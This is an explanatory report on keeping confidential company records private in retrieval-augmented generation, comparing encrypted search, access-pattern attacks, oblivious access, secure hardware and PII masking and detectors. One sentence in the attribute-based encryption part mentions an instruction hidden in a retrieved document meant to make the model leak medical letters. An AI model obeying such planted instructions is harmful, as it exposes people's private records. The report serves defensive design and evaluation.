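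Labels stored beside the embeddings can reveal the same thing. A host can filter by role without reading the role's name if the software always encrypts the same name to the same value. IronCore Labs recommends this method for fields that people need to search. The host would still see that 500 chunks had the same label, even though it would not see the words "Leeds payroll".

### Comparing distances without revealing them

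Some schemes reveal less to the server. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data (2025)* presents distance comparison encryption, which lets the server determine which of two stored embeddings is closer to the question but not how far away either one is. The comparison is exact, so noise never changes the order of the chunks.

This requires more storage and calculation. A stored embedding with *d* numbers grows to 8*d* + 64 numbers, so 768 become 6,208. Each comparison takes 4*d* + 32 multiplications, or 3,104 in this case.

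*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* stores each embedding twice, once encrypted with DCPE and once with distance comparison encryption. The second copy allows exact comparisons, but the DCPE copy still leaks approximate distances to the server. A buyer should therefore judge such a combination by its weaker encryption.

### Hiding the distances between stored chunks

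A search only needs the distances between the question and the chunks. CAPRISE, the encryption method in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, is designed to preserve those distances while hiding the distances between chunks.

CAPRISE does this by dividing the noise unevenly. DCPE allows noise of up to *s* × *β* ÷ 4 on every embedding. CAPRISE allows half as much on a question and one and a half times as much on a stored chunk. With *s* at 10 and *β* at 0.2, its limits are 0.25 for a question and 0.75 for a chunk. The table shows how much the noise can change each kind of distance in this example.

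| Distance between | DCPE | CAPRISE |
|---|---|---|
| A question and a chunk | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| Two chunks | up to 1 | up to 1.5 |
| Two questions | up to 1 | up to 0.5 |

CAPRISE therefore gives the same guarantee as DCPE for ordinary searches but a weaker one for distances between chunks. Suppose one pair of chunks is 0.5 apart and another pair is 0.75 apart. DCPE turns the first distance into a value between 4 and 6 and the second into a value between 6.5 and 8.5, so the second is still larger. With CAPRISE, the ranges are 3.5 to 6.5 and 6 to 9, which overlap, so the order can reverse.

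The paper presents this as proof that CAPRISE hides the relationships between chunks, but the proof only shows that the order of the distances can change under certain conditions. It does not show that such changes are common or that the host learns nothing. In 768 dimensions, the two distances would almost always fall within 0.15 of 5.1 and 7.6, so the host would still see that the first pair is closer.

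The experiment in the paper is better evidence, though it supports a weaker claim. It ranks stored embeddings by their distance from a chosen one, before and after encryption. For every embedding size tested, the ranking under CAPRISE matched the original less closely than the ranking under DCPE. But a ranking of thousands of embeddings can change a lot when near-ties swap places, even if the main clusters remain visible. CAPRISE seems to only partly hide the relationships between chunks.

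### How well CAPRISE works

CAPRISE encrypts 2,339 embeddings a second, so it would take about four seconds to encrypt the company's 10,000. The paper compares this with 250 to 300 a second for RemoteRAG, an earlier design that uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The RemoteRAG figure comes from its own publication, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. Both figures measure encryption speed, which is a poor guide to how quickly either system answers questions.

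The paper also tested CAPRISE against vec2text, with *s* at 3 and *β* at 0.2. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for matching sequences of words, fell from 83 to 12. A second score, which probably counts matching words in any order, fell from 0.95 to 0.49. Many of the matching words may be common ones such as "the", but the result suggests that some of the content could still be recovered. The paper does not mention rescaling the encrypted embeddings first or training the attack on encrypted examples, so an attacker who did either might recover more.

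Since CAPRISE adds less noise to questions, the host can more easily tell when two questions are similar. The full design therefore adds separate random noise to each question before encrypting it. The search then has to return more candidates to be sure of including the right ones. The application decrypts the candidates, ranks them again and keeps the best.

In a store of 100,000 embeddings with 768 numbers each, recovering the true top ten required 108 candidates with the smaller amount of noise tested and 571 with the larger. With 1,536 numbers per embedding, it required 245 and 1,492. The extra candidates are needed because of the noise added to the question, so a company that accepted weaker protection for questions could avoid them by using CAPRISE without that noise. The paper does not separately report how often CAPRISE alone finds the right chunks.

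Downloading 571 chunks instead of ten may be acceptable for occasional questions, but it adds network traffic and decryption to every search. The application must also discard the extra candidates before it builds the prompt. Otherwise, the language model's provider would receive hundreds of confidential chunks unnecessarily.

### What access patterns reveal

Even if the host learned nothing from the embeddings, it could still see which chunks it returned for each question. Two chunks that often appear in the same results are probably about the same subject. In *More Than You Expect!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how much a host can learn from this access pattern alone.

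The attacker is a server that runs every search correctly and logs the results. It has no key and cannot read any documents, embeddings or questions. It does not add questions or change data, so the company would not notice anything unusual. Each record keeps the same identifier, so the server can recognise it when it appears again. The server also knows the possible categories, such as the departments of a hospital, and tries to assign each record to one.

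Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In one, the server also had the correct categories for 1 per cent of the records. In the other, it had only the approximate share of records in each category. The attack used 2,000 searches in each of four collections. The table shows how often it assigned the right category to the records that appeared, compared with always choosing the most common category.

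| Collection | Categories | Most common category | Only shares known | 1% of categories known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo Answers (questions) | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% |

When the attacker knew none of the categories, the attack did worse than the simple guess on the medical questions and images, and its results on news articles varied widely between runs. Knowing even a few categories was enough for it to beat the simple guess everywhere. It also identified the subject of the searches themselves, with 87.4 per cent accuracy for news and 52.5 per cent for medical questions.

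After just 100 searches, the attack correctly classified 80 per cent of the news articles but only 33 per cent of the medical questions. A company whose staff ask 200 questions a day would reach 2,000 in ten days.

However, each search in the main test returned 100 records, while a RAG system might return five. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy at first rises with the number of results, so such a system probably leaks less per question. CAPRISE would raise the number again because it retrieves extra candidates to protect the question. These might hide which ten chunks the application kept, but they would also show the host more records that belong together.

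A server could learn some categories from outside sources. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an encrypted collection of research papers that keeps the papers' public identifiers, which anyone could look up in a catalogue. The invented company can avoid this by giving its chunks random identifiers. The list of permitted chunks sent with each question is a more direct leak, because the host can see from it that the same 500 chunks belong together.

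The attack reveals categories rather than text, but a category can be sensitive, such as a diagnosis in a hospital's store. At the invented company, the host could infer from a sudden rise in questions about redundancy that job cuts are coming, even if it could not read the questions.

### More noise does not hide the pattern

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Quiver, an open-source vector database that supports DCPE. They set *β* to 1.6, which made the search much less accurate. It found only 69 to 77 per cent of the records an exact search would return.

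The noise had almost no effect on the attack. With 1 per cent of the categories known, the attack correctly classified 84.2 per cent of the news articles, 64.7 per cent of the Yahoo questions, 46.9 per cent of the medical questions and 27.1 per cent of the images. The noise replaced some of the right records with others, but usually with ones about the same subject, so the overall pattern remained. Raising *β* would harm staff who need accurate answers long before it stopped this attack.

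Replacing each identifier with a fixed code does not help, because the server can recognise the code just as easily. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a system that regularly changes every identifier so that the server cannot link old ones to new ones. These changes greatly weakened the attack unless the server relearned some categories after each one. They do not present this as a practical defence, because other information could still link the records. For example, if a record's encrypted embedding stays the same under its new identifier, the server could match the two copies.

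Some cryptographic methods hide which records a search returns, but they require much more computation. A small company can avoid this by searching on its own application server. The embeddings of 10,000 chunks, with 768 numbers each, take up about 31 megabytes, so they easily fit in memory. If the server also keeps the chunks, the outside host needs to store only an encrypted backup and sees no searches.

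The company could then encrypt the backup with ordinary encryption, which hides the distances as well as the text. It would still have to secure the application server, but that server already holds the key and handles readable chunks in the original design. For a store of this size, local search seems better than DCPE or CAPRISE. Searchable encryption makes more sense when the store is too large for the company's own machines, or when the company cannot run a search service reliably.

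## Homomorphic encryption, attribute-based keys and secure hardware

A company whose store is too large for its own machines has to let an outside host search it. With DCPE, that host can see roughly how far apart the embeddings are. Homomorphic encryption can hide the distances too, because the host calculates them without being able to read the results, but it needs far more computation than DCPE.

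### Calculating a score on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so that the decrypted result matches the same arithmetic on the original numbers. Given E(2) and E(3), the encrypted forms of 2 and 3, a server can compute E(5) by adding or E(6) by multiplying, without learning any of the four numbers.

*PRAG*, the system by Li and colleagues that encrypts both documents and questions, uses a scheme called CKKS, which encrypts a whole list at once. The server can add or multiply two encrypted lists entry by entry. It can also rotate a list, which moves each number along and brings the last one round to the front. These operations are enough for a dot product. Take a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a chunk at (1, 0), whose similarity is 0.6:

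1. The server multiplies the lists: E(0.6, 0.8) × E(1, 0) = E(0.6, 0).
2. It rotates the result by one place: E(0, 0.6).
3. It adds the two: E(0.6, 0) + E(0, 0.6) = E(0.6, 0.6).

Both entries now hold the score, but only someone with the key can read it. Even a list of 1,024 numbers needs only ten rounds of rotation and addition, because each round halves the number of separate sums.

CKKS gives approximate results because every operation adds a small error, and multiplication adds more than addition. The score might therefore decrypt as 0.6001. These errors can change the ranking only when scores are nearly tied. If no score is wrong by more than 0.001, two chunks stay in the right order whenever their true scores differ by more than 0.002.

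Finding the best chunks is harder than scoring them because the server cannot identify the highest encrypted score. It can approximate a comparison between scores, but the result is also encrypted. For a small store, the server could return every score and let the company's software choose. A large store needs an index so that the server doesn't have to score every chunk.

### How PRAG searches an encrypted index

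In *PRAG*, the client (here, the company's application server) encrypts each embedding and uploads it with an identifier. The client also uploads evaluation keys, which let the host compute on the encrypted embeddings but not decrypt them.

The host then builds a two-level index. It sorts the encrypted embeddings into clusters and sends each cluster's encrypted centre to the client, which decrypts and stores it. Within each cluster, the host links every embedding to some of its neighbours, as in the HNSW indexes that ordinary vector databases use.

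When the payroll clerk asks a question, the client compares its embedding with the cluster centres and picks the most promising clusters. A client-side language model writes several variants of the question to suit each cluster. The client encrypts their embeddings and sends them to the host, which follows the links in the chosen clusters and returns identifiers with encrypted scores. The client then combines the results, ranks them again and passes the text of the best chunks to the language model.

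Li and colleagues offer two ways to follow the links. In PRAG-I, the host works alone, using approximate comparisons. In PRAG-II, the host sends encrypted distances to the client at each step, and the client decrypts them and replies with the next link. They tested both on 100,000 samples from a public set of trivia questions, retrieving ten results each time.

| | PRAG-I | PRAG-II |
|---|---|---|
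| Time per question | 1.29 seconds | 7.91 seconds |
| Data sent per question | 4.1 MB | 78.5 MB |
| Recall | 72.45% | 74.45% |
| Time to build the index | 398 seconds | 289 seconds |
| Time to add one embedding | 7.3 milliseconds | 5.4 milliseconds |

This is a large improvement over four earlier encrypted schemes, which took between 166 seconds and more than an hour per question in the same tests. It is still far slower than ordinary search, which Kermarrec and colleagues timed at 49 questions a second.

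The recall figures are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues did not run an unencrypted search on the same data. PRAG-II should return nearly the same results as an unencrypted search of the same index, so the index itself may cause most of the misses. A buyer would need that comparison to judge how much the encryption lowers recall and whether the loss is acceptable.

They give no storage figure either. When Zhu, Patel and colleagues, whose own system is described below, tested a different homomorphic design, 100,000 embeddings grew from 0.19 to 9.1 gigabytes, about 48 times their original size. At that rate, the invented company's 31 megabytes of embeddings would become about 1.5 gigabytes, which is manageable. The same design would have needed more than a terabyte for nine million passages.

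The published PRAG-I protocol does not make clear how the host chooses which link to follow next, since it has no key and cannot read the outcome of a comparison. The protocol also takes the text of the retrieved chunks from a database on the client's side. A company that already keeps all its text locally could probably keep the much smaller embeddings there too, and would then not need encrypted search.

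The host can still watch which links each search follows. In a simulated attack, this revealed 34.7 per cent of the links in the index. Adding three dummy searches for every ten real ones cut the figure to 6.8 per cent and made searches 28 per cent slower. Also re-encrypting and rebuilding the index after every 1,000 questions cut it to 1.1 per cent. At 200 questions a day, the company would have to rebuild every five days. These tests measured how much of the index an attacker could reconstruct, whereas the access-pattern attack in the previous section guessed the subject of each record.

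Researchers disagree about whether homomorphic search is ready for use. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* rates the overhead of encrypted retrieval as very high and places the technique at the research stage. Kurilenko (2026), in *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search*, considers fully homomorphic search sound but too slow for a million documents, and encrypts only the question homomorphically. PRAG's results suggest that searching 100,000 embeddings is manageable if staff can wait a second or more.

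A homomorphic index also has to stay secure for as long as its records are sensitive. CKKS and many other homomorphic schemes depend on the difficulty of certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If someone found a much faster way to solve those problems, a host that had kept an old copy of the index might be able to read it, even if the company had since re-encrypted its records. A company that plans to store encrypted embeddings of medical letters with a host for decades should ask the supplier which lattice problem its product relies on and how often the supplier reviews its settings.

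### Keys that carry permissions

*PRAG* assumes a single client with a single key. Anyone who holds the key can decrypt every embedding, so the encryption cannot give a payroll clerk and an HR adviser different access.

Attribute-based encryption builds permissions into the keys. In its usual form, the company encrypts each document under a rule such as "payroll and Leeds, or HR director". A trusted office in the company gives each employee a key that contains that person's attributes, and the key opens a document only if those attributes satisfy the rule. A well-designed scheme stops people from pooling their keys, so a Leeds engineer and a Bristol payroll clerk cannot together open a pay letter that requires both "payroll" and "Leeds". Because the calculations are slow, software normally encrypts the document with an ordinary key and uses attribute-based encryption only to protect that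 key.

The rule looks the same as one in attribute-based access control, but encryption enforces it even when a server fails to check it. If a faulty filter returns a disciplinary file to the clerk, the clerk receives ciphertext that their key cannot decrypt.

*SecureRAG*, a design presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, combines this method with homomorphic search. The host searches encrypted embeddings homomorphically, and the user then fetches the matching documents, which are protected by attribute-based encryption. In the running example, the search might find three pay letters and two medical letters. The clerk's key would open only the pay letters, so only those could enter the prompt. A malicious instruction hidden in one of them could not make the model reveal the medical letters, because the model would never receive their text.

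If the search covers the whole store, this split works like filtering after the search, and narrow access can leave the model with little to read. The clerk's software could also detect that the other results exist. The company could avoid both problems with a separate index for each group of readers, or by telling the host which chunks to search, but either would show the host which records belong together.

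*SecureRAG* reports 0.05 seconds of overhead, far less than PRAG's 1.29 seconds. A buyer should repeat the measurement on a store of realistic size. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* notes that the design depends heavily on efficient homomorphic operations.

### A key for each user

A simpler approach is to give each user an ordinary encryption key. In *Privacy-Aware RAG*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) encrypt each user's chunks and embeddings with AES, a fast and widely used standard. When a user asks a question, the system finds and decrypts that user's records, then ranks them together with any public documents. Other users' records stay encrypted, so they cannot reach the prompt in readable form.

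The search itself runs on readable embeddings. Li and colleagues object that this breaks the protection at the most sensitive stage. Their criticism is fair if the host does the ranking. But if the company's application server does the ranking, the host sees only ciphertext, and the method is a practical form of local search.

Personal keys suit records that only one person reads, but they work less well for a pay letter that two clerks and a manager may read, because the company would have to store three encrypted copies or share a key. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) acknowledges a related limit, that its framework's strict encryption and separation for each user can conflict with searching a shared index.

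Zhou, Feng and Yang also propose a chained version for more sensitive data. Each encrypted record contains the address of the next one and the key to it. A user with the first key can open the whole chain, but an outsider cannot tell where it continues. The company could not use such a chain to share only one record, because whoever opened that record would also get the key to everything after it.

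### When someone changes role

Suppose the clerk moves from Leeds to Bristol. With a permission filter, an administrator updates the clerk's office and the next search excludes the Leeds files. Encryption makes this harder, because even after the clerk receives a Bristol key, the old key still opens any Leeds document that the company encrypted under the old rule.

The thorough remedy is to re-encrypt the 500 Leeds chunks and give new keys to everyone who still needs them. Changing only the protection on each document's ordinary key isn't enough, because the clerk's software may have saved that key. Re-encryption would take seconds for 500 chunks, but it could become a constant burden with millions of documents and frequent staff changes. The company could limit the work by giving keys an expiry date, but the clerk would keep access until then, and the documents would need regular re-encryption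 to make the old keys useless.

Most companies would do better to keep the keys on a server than to give them to employees. The server checks an employee's current role and decrypts records on their behalf, so revoking access means changing one entry. This loses some of the benefit of attribute-based encryption, since an intruder who controls the server can use every key on it. It still protects the records from the host and from anyone who steals the database.

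If a system encrypts its embeddings with one homomorphic key, a departing employee with a copy of the key could decrypt the whole index, and the company would have to re-encrypt all 10,000 embeddings with a new key. No method can take back text that the employee has already read or saved.

### Fetching a record without revealing which one

Encrypting the records does not hide which ones the host returns. Private information retrieval does, by making the host process every record each time.

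Suppose the host holds four records with the values 7, 3, 9 and 4, and the client wants the third. The client sends four encrypted selectors, E(0), E(0), E(1) and E(0). The host multiplies each record by its selector and adds the results:

7 × E(0) + 3 × E(0) + 9 × E(1) + 4 × E(0) = E(9)

The client decrypts the answer and gets 9. All four selectors look like random data to the host, so it cannot tell which records the client doesn't want and cannot skip any.

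Sending 10,000 selectors for every chunk would be wasteful. The usual improvement, shown in lecture slides from Stanford, is to arrange the records in a grid. With a 100-by-100 grid, the client sends 100 selectors to pick a column and receives the 100 encrypted records in it. The host still has to process all 10,000 records.

Question answering adds to this work, because the model needs the text of several chunks. *PIR-RAG* (2025) points out that many private search methods return only document numbers, so the client must then make a series of resource-intensive requests for the text. It instead divides the store into clusters beforehand and fetches a whole cluster at once. If the invented company had 100 clusters of 100 chunks, the client would download 100 chunks and keep five. The clerk might not be allowed to read some of the other 95, so the download should go to the application server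 rather than the clerk's laptop.

### Hiding the question from the owner of the documents

Some private search systems protect only the question. Li and colleagues list several in which the host can read every document. These systems suit a company that wants to search someone else's collection, such as a legal library, without revealing what it is researching, but they would not protect the payroll store.

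*RemoteRAG* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the amount of encrypted computation by narrowing the search first. The user adds random noise to the question's embedding and sends the result to the cloud, which selects the nearest documents. The user also sends the true embedding, homomorphically encrypted. The cloud calculates encrypted distances to the selected documents only, and the user decrypts these distances to choose the closest documents.

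With a million documents, this took 0.67 seconds and 46.66 kilobytes of traffic, compared with 2.72 hours and 1.43 gigabytes when the encrypted calculation was applied to every document.

The noisy embedding would still reveal the question's general subject to the cloud, and the formal limit on leakage is very loose. Cheng and colleagues define a privacy budget *ε*. For two possible questions whose embeddings are a distance *d* apart, a given noisy embedding may be at most *e*<sup>*εd*</sup> times as likely to come from one as from the other. For embeddings with 768 numbers, they suggest an *ε* of at least 7,680. At that value, the noise moves the embedding by about 0.1 on average, and the permitted ratio for two questions 0.1 apart is *e*<sup>768</sup>, a number with more than 300 digits. The guarantee therefore rules out almost nothing, even for fairly similar questions. The better evidence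 for privacy is that existing inversion attacks failed in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

The user's choice of documents can also reveal the question, because the average of their embeddings may be closer to the true question than the noisy embedding was. In that case, Cheng and colleagues recommend oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets the user decrypt only the chosen documents without the cloud learning which ones they are. However, the cloud has to send every candidate document in encrypted form.

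### Oblivious access to an encrypted store

Oblivious RAM hides access patterns from a host that stores encrypted records. The client encrypts the records and spreads them through a tree on the host's server. It keeps a private list of which path, from the root to a leaf, holds each record. To read a record, the client downloads everything on that record's path and assigns the record to a new random path. It then re-encrypts the contents and writes them back. A second request for the same record usually leads to a different path, so the host cannot link the two.

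This creates extra traffic. In a tree with 8,192 leaves and room for four records at each node, every path has 56 slots, and the client downloads all of them to read one record.

An ordinary vector search would multiply this overhead because it visits many embeddings in turn. *Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of visits and the waiting between them. In a collection of a million image embeddings, an ordinary search needed 36 steps and visited more than 1,000 embeddings. The *Compass* client keeps a compressed copy of the index, 1 to 3 per cent of its full size, and uses it to skip neighbours that lie in the wrong direction. It also fetches several likely embeddings at once. The client calculates all the distances, and the host only stores data.

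Compass lost little accuracy. On nine million web passages, Zhu and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked the first relevant result, with 1 meaning always first. Compass averaged 0.35, ordinary HNSW search 0.36 and exhaustive search 0.37. Searches took around a second or less.

More measurements are available for an earlier version of the system. Each search of 100,000 embeddings transferred 19 megabytes in eight exchanges with the server, and each search of the nine million passages transferred 562 megabytes in 16. The later version must transfer much less while the user waits, because its slower test network carries only about 50 megabytes a second. The host needed two to three times as much space as the plain embeddings take up, and the client needed between 4 and 334 megabytes of memory.

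Zhu and colleagues assume that the host may be actively malicious, whereas most designs assume it follows the rules. Their client detects when the host alters data. The host can still see when an operation happens, whether it is a search or an update, and roughly how much data the company has. Sharing records between users is not a focus of the design, but the invented company could work around this by making its application server the only client and filtering by role there. The search returns document identifiers, so the application would also have to fetch the chunks' text obliviously, because an ordinary download would show the host which chunks the search had found.

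Private search is improving quickly. *BiSON* (Das, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) adapted oblivious RAM to work from disk and searched a billion embeddings in milliseconds. It was up to 23.5 times faster than Compass and used up to 28 times less traffic. *Pisces* (Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined private search by meaning with private keyword search and came within 1.87 per cent of the accuracy of unprotected search.

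| System | Can the host read the records? | Can the host see which ones match? | Reported time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAG | No | Partly, mixed with dummy searches | 1.29 to 7.91 seconds for 100,000 embeddings |
| RemoteRAG | Yes | Not if the user fetches them by oblivious transfer | 0.67 seconds for a million documents |
| Compass | No | No | Around a second or less for up to nine million embeddings |
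| BiSON | No | No | Milliseconds for a billion embeddings |

For a large confidential store, oblivious access now looks more promising than homomorphic search. It hides more from the host, handles larger collections and loses little accuracy. It needs a trusted machine to run the search, but a company with its own application server already has one.

### Getting the text to the model

After any of these searches, the application holds five readable chunks and must pass them to a language model. *SecureRAG* can work with models adapted to encrypted input, but running a large model that way is still far too slow for ordinary use.

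Running the model on the company's own machines keeps the chunks inside the company. A local model may be weaker than the best hosted models, but the two can be used together. Suppose the clerk asks whether a colleague's sick pay is correct. The local model could send a hosted model a general question about how sick-pay rules work, without mentioning the colleague, and then apply the answer to the pay letter locally. The system needs a way to determine which questions are safe to send out, and a mistake there would reveal the details it is meant to protect.

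The company might instead use a provider that it already trusts with the same records. If a cloud provider already hosts the company's email and personnel files in readable form, letting that provider also run the model adds fewer new risks than sending the chunks to a new one. Encrypting the index against that host would achieve little, because the host could read the originals.

### Secure hardware

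A third choice is secure hardware, in which the processor sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, and encrypts its contents whenever they leave the chip for main memory. The operating system and the provider's administrators can start or stop the program inside, but they cannot read its data.

The company also needs proof that its prompt will reach such an area and not an ordinary server. Remote attestation works as follows:

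1. The provider loads the model and its software into the protected area.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
3. The company's application checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it has approved.
4. If they match, the application opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, and sends the prompt.

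The fingerprint shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. If the approved version writes prompts to a log outside the protected area, attestation will still succeed and the prompts will leak. Someone independent of the provider therefore has to inspect the software, and the company has to repeat the approval after each update.

The same hardware could run the search. The software would decrypt the embeddings inside the protected area and search them using an ordinary index and role filters. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* says this has lower overhead than homomorphic retrieval and allows more flexible similarity calculations. It is probably the most practical design for a company that has to use an outside host for both the index and the model. Large cloud companies already rent out such machines, including some with graphics cards that can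 run large language models.

This approach depends entirely on the security of the hardware. Zhu and colleagues rejected it for Compass because enclaves have many side channels, which are clues such as timing or memory use that reveal what a program is doing. Some side-channel attacks defeat attestation altogether. Physical access to the server increases the risk. In TEE.fail, an attack that researchers disclosed in October 2025, a cheap device attached to a server's memory extracted secret keys from protected areas on current Intel and AMD machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker pass off an ordinary server as a protected one.

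An attacker needs physical access to the machine to do this, so secure hardware still helps against a remote intruder or a curious administrator. It is weaker against the provider itself, whose staff can open the server. Running the model on the company's own machines seems safer for the medical letters, where a leak would do the most harm and only a few people ask questions.

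## Masking sensitive details in records and answers

Permissions and encryption control who can open a record. Masking changes the text so that whoever handles it afterwards does not receive the sensitive details. In the running example, the payroll clerk needs the letter that reduces a colleague's pay but not the diagnosis in it. The company can mask the diagnosis before indexing the letter, after retrieving it, or in the finished answer.

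### Where to mask

If the company masks the letter before indexing, the diagnosis never reaches the embedding model, the index's host, the model's provider or the logs, and a thief who copies the index doesn't get it. Nobody is waiting for an answer at this stage, so the company can use slow, thorough software and have a person check the most sensitive files.

However, as Bodea and colleagues point out, the search may need personal information to find the right chunks. If the software replaces every name, a question about a named colleague no longer matches that colleague's letters. Masking before indexing also hides details from readers who are allowed to see them. An HR adviser permitted to know the diagnosis could learn it from the assistant only if the company kept a second, unmasked copy under stricter permissions.

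Masking the finished answer doesn't affect the search, and the details masked can depend on who is asking. The adviser could read the diagnosis while the clerk reads "medical reasons". But the company then has to trust every earlier part of the system, including the model's provider, with the full text.

As a compromise, the application server can mask the five retrieved chunks before it builds the prompt. The search can still use the names, but the provider doesn't receive them. If the server replaces each name with a placeholder, it can put the names back into the answer. However, the model may answer badly if it needs a masked detail.

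| Where the company masks | Who never receives the masked details | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before indexing | Embedding service, index's host, model's provider and readers | Searches and answers lose those facts for everyone |
| After retrieval, before the prompt | Model's provider, and readers unless the server restores the details | The model may lack a fact it needs |
| In the finished answer | Readers only | Every earlier part of the system handles the full text |

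The company could use all three methods. It could remove bank details and diagnoses before indexing, since few people need the assistant to find them. It could then replace names before text enters the prompt, and check the answer for any sensitive details that remain.

### Deleting, replacing, generalising or refusing

Suppose a letter states that Anna Reed has received 80 per cent pay since 3 March because of chemotherapy. Once the software has found the sensitive details, it can treat them in four ways:

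| Action | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Delete | "Has received 80 per cent pay since 3 March." |
| Replace | "Employee 17 has received 80 per cent pay since 3 March because of Condition 4." |
| Generalise | "An employee in Leeds has received reduced pay since the spring for medical reasons." |
| Refuse | No answer |

Deleting sensitive details is simple, but it can leave sentences that neither the search nor the model can use. Consistent placeholders keep more of the information. For example, if Anna Reed is "Employee 17" in every document, the model can still connect her pay letter with her absence record. Anyone who reads the masked documents can connect them too, and one recognisable detail would then identify her in all of them. The company also has to protect the table that links placeholders to names.

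Generalising usually gives the most readable answer, but it takes judgement. "Medical reasons" may be vague enough for the clerk, whereas "a cancer-related absence" is not. Refusing is safest when the whole answer is sensitive, but it also withholds the pay reduction, which the clerk is entitled to know. These refusals depend on what the answer contains, unlike the role-based refusals described earlier.

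### Finding the details

Pattern rules match text with a fixed format. A British National Insurance number, for example, has two letters, six digits and a final letter. A rule can check for nearby words such as "insurance" to avoid flagging a part number with the same format. Such rules are fast and predictable, but Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, say they tend to flag too much and miss unfamiliar formats.

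Named-entity recognisers are models that mark people, places, organisations and dates in a text. They use the surrounding words, so they can often distinguish "Reading" the town from "Reading" the activity. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines such a recogniser with pattern rules.

A language model can also do the checking. The company describes in ordinary language what counts as sensitive, and the model either lists the sensitive details or judges the answer as a whole. It could recognise "her appointments at the oncology ward" as medical information even though the phrase names no illness. This takes longer and costs more, and if an outside company runs the model, that company also receives the text.

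Sensitivity labels apply to whole documents. A person or program marks a file "Confidential: HR", and data loss prevention (DLP) rules then block or restrict its use. A label can protect a document that contains no recognisable identifiers, such as a redundancy plan. But it does not show which sentences are sensitive, and it works only if the software enforces it, which Copilot failed to do with labelled emails in early 2026.

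According to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), working systems often combine pattern rules, entity recognisers and other trained classifiers. The paper deals with leaks in the reasoning that some models write before their answers. A company that displays or stores this reasoning has to check it too.

### How well detectors work

A detector's recall is the share of sensitive details it finds, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Any sensitive detail it misses leaks, and any wrong flag removes harmless information.

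In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested a free 1.5-billion-parameter detector from OpenAI. The table shows the detector's results without extra training.

| Kind of text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General examples (AI4Privacy) | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| General examples (Nemotron) | 46.4% | 70.4% |
| Customer support, English | 46.2% | 84.1% |
| Customer support, Spanish | 53.8% | 80.5% |
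| Financial, English | 63.8% | 49.0% |
| Medical, English | 32.4% | 81.8% |
| Legal, English | 31.4% | 81.4% |

In the medical texts, the filter found about four in five details, but two-thirds of its flags counted as wrong. Many of these errors may be harmless, because Uppala accepted a flag only if it began and ended in exactly the right place. If the correct answer is "Anna Reed" and the filter marks "Mrs Anna Reed", this counts as one miss and one false alarm, even though the name would have been masked. The financial result is more worrying, because the filter handled formatted account numbers well but missed details in running text, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits.

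The type of detail matters a great deal. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Type of detail | Customer support, English | Medical, English |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Account numbers | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| People's names | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Postal addresses | 0.30 | 0.46 |

On the customer-support texts, the F1 score stayed between 0.53 and 0.65 in six Western European languages. Scores varied much more in a separate test of people's names in general text, from 0.40 in English and 0.27 in Hindi to 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. The filter is meant to pick out private details rather than every name, so low scores on this test are partly expected. The gap between languages is still a concern for a company whose staff have names from many countries or write in other scripts. Uppala found that how the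 model splits words into tokens did not explain the gap, and considers the model's training data the most likely cause.

A company can improve on these figures with its own labelled examples. An older language model outperformed the filter on general English data after training on about 500 labelled texts, and on French, German and Spanish customer support data after 100. On medical text it needed about 1,000 and scored only slightly higher, at 0.473 against the filter's 0.464.

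### The most sensitive details

Detectors' average scores can hide poor results on the details that would do the most harm if exposed. For *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) created records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal detail and tested five detectors on 1,000 of the records. They counted a flag as correct if it overlapped a detail of the same type. The most sensitive group of details included health, religion, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth.

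| Detector | Overall F1 | Recall for the most sensitive details |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.20 | 7% |
| GLiNER, an entity recogniser | 0.32 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.51 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 77% |

The two language models did much better than Presidio, especially on incomplete details such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2 per cent of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 per cent. However, the records were invented, and Vats and colleagues warn that invented text may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real documents do. Much of the Privacy Filter's 57 per cent came from broad labels for identity and account numbers, and it had difficulty with categories such as religion. When Vats and colleagues scored the filter by exact boundaries, its overall F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.17, which is a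 reason to read Uppala's figures more generously.

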